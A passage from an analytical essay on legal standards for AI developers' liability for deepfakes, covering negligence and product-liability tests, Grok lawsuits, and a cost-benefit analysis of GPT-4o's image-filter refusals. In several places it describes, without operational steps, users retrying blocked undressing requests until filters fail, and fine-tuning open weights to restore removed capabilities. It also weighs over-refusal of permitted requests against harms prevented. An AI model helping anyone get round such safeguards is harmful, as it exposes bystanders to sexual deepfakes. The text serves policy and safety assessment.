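The burden is the work of reviewing suspensions and the harm to honest customers suspended by mistake. Unless that burden is large, the company should have suspended him, regardless of what its competitors did.

This standard allows for filter failures and focuses on cheap precautions that a company left out. It also takes users' interests into account, unlike a ban on all prohibited output. But applying it requires numbers, and nobody has a good figure for how often people try to make such pictures or for how much the humiliation should count.

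Courts rarely do this calculation. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions and never applied it. According to Wright, courts instead consider the rights of the people involved and the relationships between them. Here, adding up everyone's gains and losses can hide the fact that customers enjoy the benefits of a lenient filter while the woman in the photograph, who may never have used the service, bears the risk.

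Product liability law uses a similar comparison but applies it to the product. The California Supreme Court held that a jury must focus on the product and not on the manufacturer's conduct, so a careful company can still be liable for a defective design. California has two tests for a defect. One, described in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), requires a product to be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, even if someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. This test fits deepfakes badly because the consumer got the picture he wanted and the injured person is a bystander.

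The other test weighs risks against benefits. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* lists the relevant evidence, including past failures, the product's benefits, and the cost and feasibility of a safer design. In New Jersey, the omitted alternative design must have been "practical, feasible, and safer overall", according to the state's courts. An image editor that suspends persistent offenders could meet that standard, but one that refuses every picture of a person probably could not, because it would no longer do what people buy it for.

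The law on whether an image generator can be a defective product is largely undetermined, according to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*. It discusses a suit by the political influencer Ashley St. Clair, who argued in January 2026 that Grok was defective. A proposed class action in California makes similar claims. xAI argued that three of the plaintiffs had accepted terms that required them to sue in Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. The fourth is not alleged to use X, and many other people in such pictures don't use it either. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused to pause or move the case, but that ruling did not decide whether Grok was defective.

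### A minimum effort to circumvent

The security test by Creţu and colleagues measures how long a given adversary needs to succeed. A regulator could also use it as a legal or technical standard by setting a minimum time. The image editor above would fail any serious version of the test, since at ten seconds per picture a persistent user would very probably succeed within an hour.

A standard based on how much effort an attacker needs to bypass the safeguards tests their combined effect, so adding a filter that doesn't work won't help a company pass. The standard also applies to both hosted and open-weight models. But a service could pass by refusing every request, and the result holds only for the kinds of attack that testers tried.

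A time limit based on one person's attempts also doesn't show how often a large group will succeed. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a single user needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success, or roughly 83 hours at ten seconds each. But if 100,000 people each try once, about ten will succeed. A large service therefore also needs a limit on its total number of failures.

### What a stricter filter costs

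The two versions of GPT-4o's image safeguards show what weighing costs against benefits involves. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is prohibited. For a million requests, OpenAI's published scores imply the following:

| | Without chat-model refusals | With chat-model refusals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests that led to unsafe output | 45 | 29 | 16 fewer |
| Allowed requests that the service refused | 59,000 | 144,000 | 85,000 more |

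The stricter version refuses about 5,300 more allowed requests for each violation it prevents. The underlying rates come from adversarial test data, so they probably exaggerate refusals in ordinary use.

OpenAI also ran a test with text requests meant to resemble real use. In that test, the stricter version would stop about three more violations per million requests and refuse about 3,000 more allowed requests, or about 1,000 for each additional violation stopped. OpenAI rounded the scores to three decimal places, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 500 to 2,000, before accounting for sampling error. The test left out uploaded photographs, which matter most for undressing.

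Let *π* be the share of requests that are prohibited. Let *s* be the extra share of prohibited requests that the stricter version stops, and *r* the extra share of allowed requests that it refuses. The stricter version is worth having if one violation is more than

*w* = (1 − *π*) *r* / (*π* *s*)

times as bad as one mistaken refusal.

| Share of requests that are prohibited | *w* from the adversarial test | *w* from the test resembling real use |
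|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 53,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 530 | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 1 |

Whether prevention was reasonable depends heavily on how many people were asking for prohibited pictures. A filter that is too strict for an ordinary week may be right during a surge. Even if only a tenth of the sexualised pictures Grok posted in its January surge had broken a rule, a very strict filter would have been easy to justify.

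How to weigh mistaken refusals against the harm prevented is a moral judgement. If each mistaken refusal wastes one minute of a user's time, 5,300 of them waste 88 hours. Most people would probably accept that to spare someone a fake nude picture, but not to prevent an insulting cartoon. If each refusal wastes an hour, the total is about two and a half years of full-time work, and the choice becomes harder. Refusals also prevent less harm if the people refused succeed with another tool.

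No single weight suits every kind of violation, and OpenAI's overall scores combine many kinds. For erotic content alone, the adversarial test gives a *w* of about 3,500 if one request in 1,000 is prohibited. That figure is uncertain because the set had only 364 examples, and the improvement in safety comes from at most three of them.

OpenAI accepted more mistakes where it considered the harm greatest. At launch it did not allow edits to realistic photographs of children, and it tuned a classifier to label doubtful cases as children. In a test, the classifier identified 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but one in five of the pictures it put in that category were mislabelled.

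### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who cannot put a number on every harm can still work through six questions.

1. **Was the misuse foreseeable?** The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2003) tells jurors to consider what a company "knew or should have known", which includes what testing would have revealed. A company can't excuse itself by not having looked. Martin and colleagues allege that xAI had told Grok to "assume good intent" when requests mentioned teenagers or girls, and that xAI had received several reports of abuse. If they prove this, xAI will find it hard to claim surprise.
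2. **Which known safeguards did the company leave out?** The assessor should go by what was available at release and ask why the company decided against each one.
3. **Do the safeguards cover every surface?** These include the app, the website, the interface for other developers and any licensed copies. The same complaint alleges that xAI licensed its technology to companies whose customers used it to make abuse images.
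4. **Who tested the safeguards, and with what judge?** An outside test with results checked by people deserves more trust than a company's own automatic score. NIST warns that testing favours weaknesses that are already known.
5. **How quickly did the company repair failures?** The period should start when the company could first have known, and end when a new test shows that the repair worked.
6. **What did the company publish?** Readers need the failure rate, the over-refusal rate, and the definitions behind both.

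### Three designs

| | Hosted image service | Voice service with a ticked box | Open-weight image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse | Undressing people in uploaded photographs | Scam calls in a relative's voice | Fine-tuning for sexual pictures |
| Safeguard to look for | Suspension of persistent users | A live reading matched to the sample | Filtered training data |
| Surfaces to check | App, website, developer interface, licensees | Free and paid plans, every type of clone | The bare weights and popular adapters |
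| Most useful test | Edits of consenting adults' photographs | Attempts to clone consenting people's voices | Cost of restoring a removed ability |
| Possible repair | A new filter for all users | A pause on cloning until a check works | A new version, while old copies remain |
| What to publish | Failure and over-refusal rates for real people | Error rates of the consent check | What the developer removed and how long it stays removed |

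A hosted image service can do well on these questions even if some prohibited pictures get through. The company in the example did badly on the second question because it let a man keep trying after it had blocked dozens of his requests to undress the same woman.

The voice service is the hardest of the three to defend. Its misuse is well known, and live readings like Alania-2's, which turned away few genuine speakers in a small test, are a better check. Brookman adds that companies should collect credit card details to trace fraudulent audio, and should consider supervising cloning instead of leaving it to customers. A service could answer in 2025 that its competitors also relied on a ticked box, but Hand rejected that excuse in the tugs case.

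The standards differ most on open-weight releases. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, misuse can be a complete defence if the abuse or alteration was unforeseeable, but a developer can hardly claim that fine-tuning was unforeseeable. Creţu and colleagues' target for open models is that altering one should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Applied strictly, this would rule out almost any capable open image model today.

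Weighing harms against benefits makes it easier to justify releasing open weights, because they have real uses. For example, most research on concept erasure depends on them. But the developer has to weigh the harms and benefits before release, because the fifth question has no good answer afterwards.

### Where the parties disagree

Developers tend to balance preventing harm against allowing legitimate uses. OpenAI says it aims to "maximize helpfulness and creative freedom for our users while minimizing harm". In 2025 it stopped blocking all pictures of adult public figures, citing educational and satirical uses, and let them opt out instead. xAI puts more of the responsibility on users. It sued one while being sued itself, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out. The person who asks for an abusive picture may well deserve most of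 the blame, but that does not settle whether the company should have expected the request and refused it.

Victims' lawyers argue that xAI could have avoided the injuries "with minimal cost" (Martin and colleagues). They also claim that a model able to make sexualised images of adults cannot be prevented from making them of children, which would justify excluding all sexual content. The risk is serious because models can combine concepts they learned separately, but the claim is too strong for a hosted service, where filters stop many such pictures. Companies might neglect even cheap precautions because, according to Brookman, platforms are "underincentivized" to protect consumers and in many cases profit directly from fraud. Thorn's Safety by Design principles call for safeguards at every stage of development, but they are voluntary commitments and do little to change that incentive.

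Civil-liberties groups worry about who is harmed by a filter's mistakes. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) calls for "responsible and equitable design, deployment, and use" of new technologies. NIST cites a study in which most adults viewed Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age. A filter that learned from such judgements could protect Black girls less well, so an assessor should ask for error rates by group, since an average can hide unequal treatment. Writers at Techdirt have raised a different concern about Minnesota's ban, which has no exception for consent or satire.

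Defenders of open models want assessors to count only the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* takes this approach, which is fair to a developer whose model is no better at undressing people in photos than one already in wide use. But each developer can use the previous release as the baseline, and ten models that are each slightly easier to misuse than the last can together add a lot of risk. Developers who rely on this argument should test their model against the best one available at the time and publish the comparison before they release the weights.
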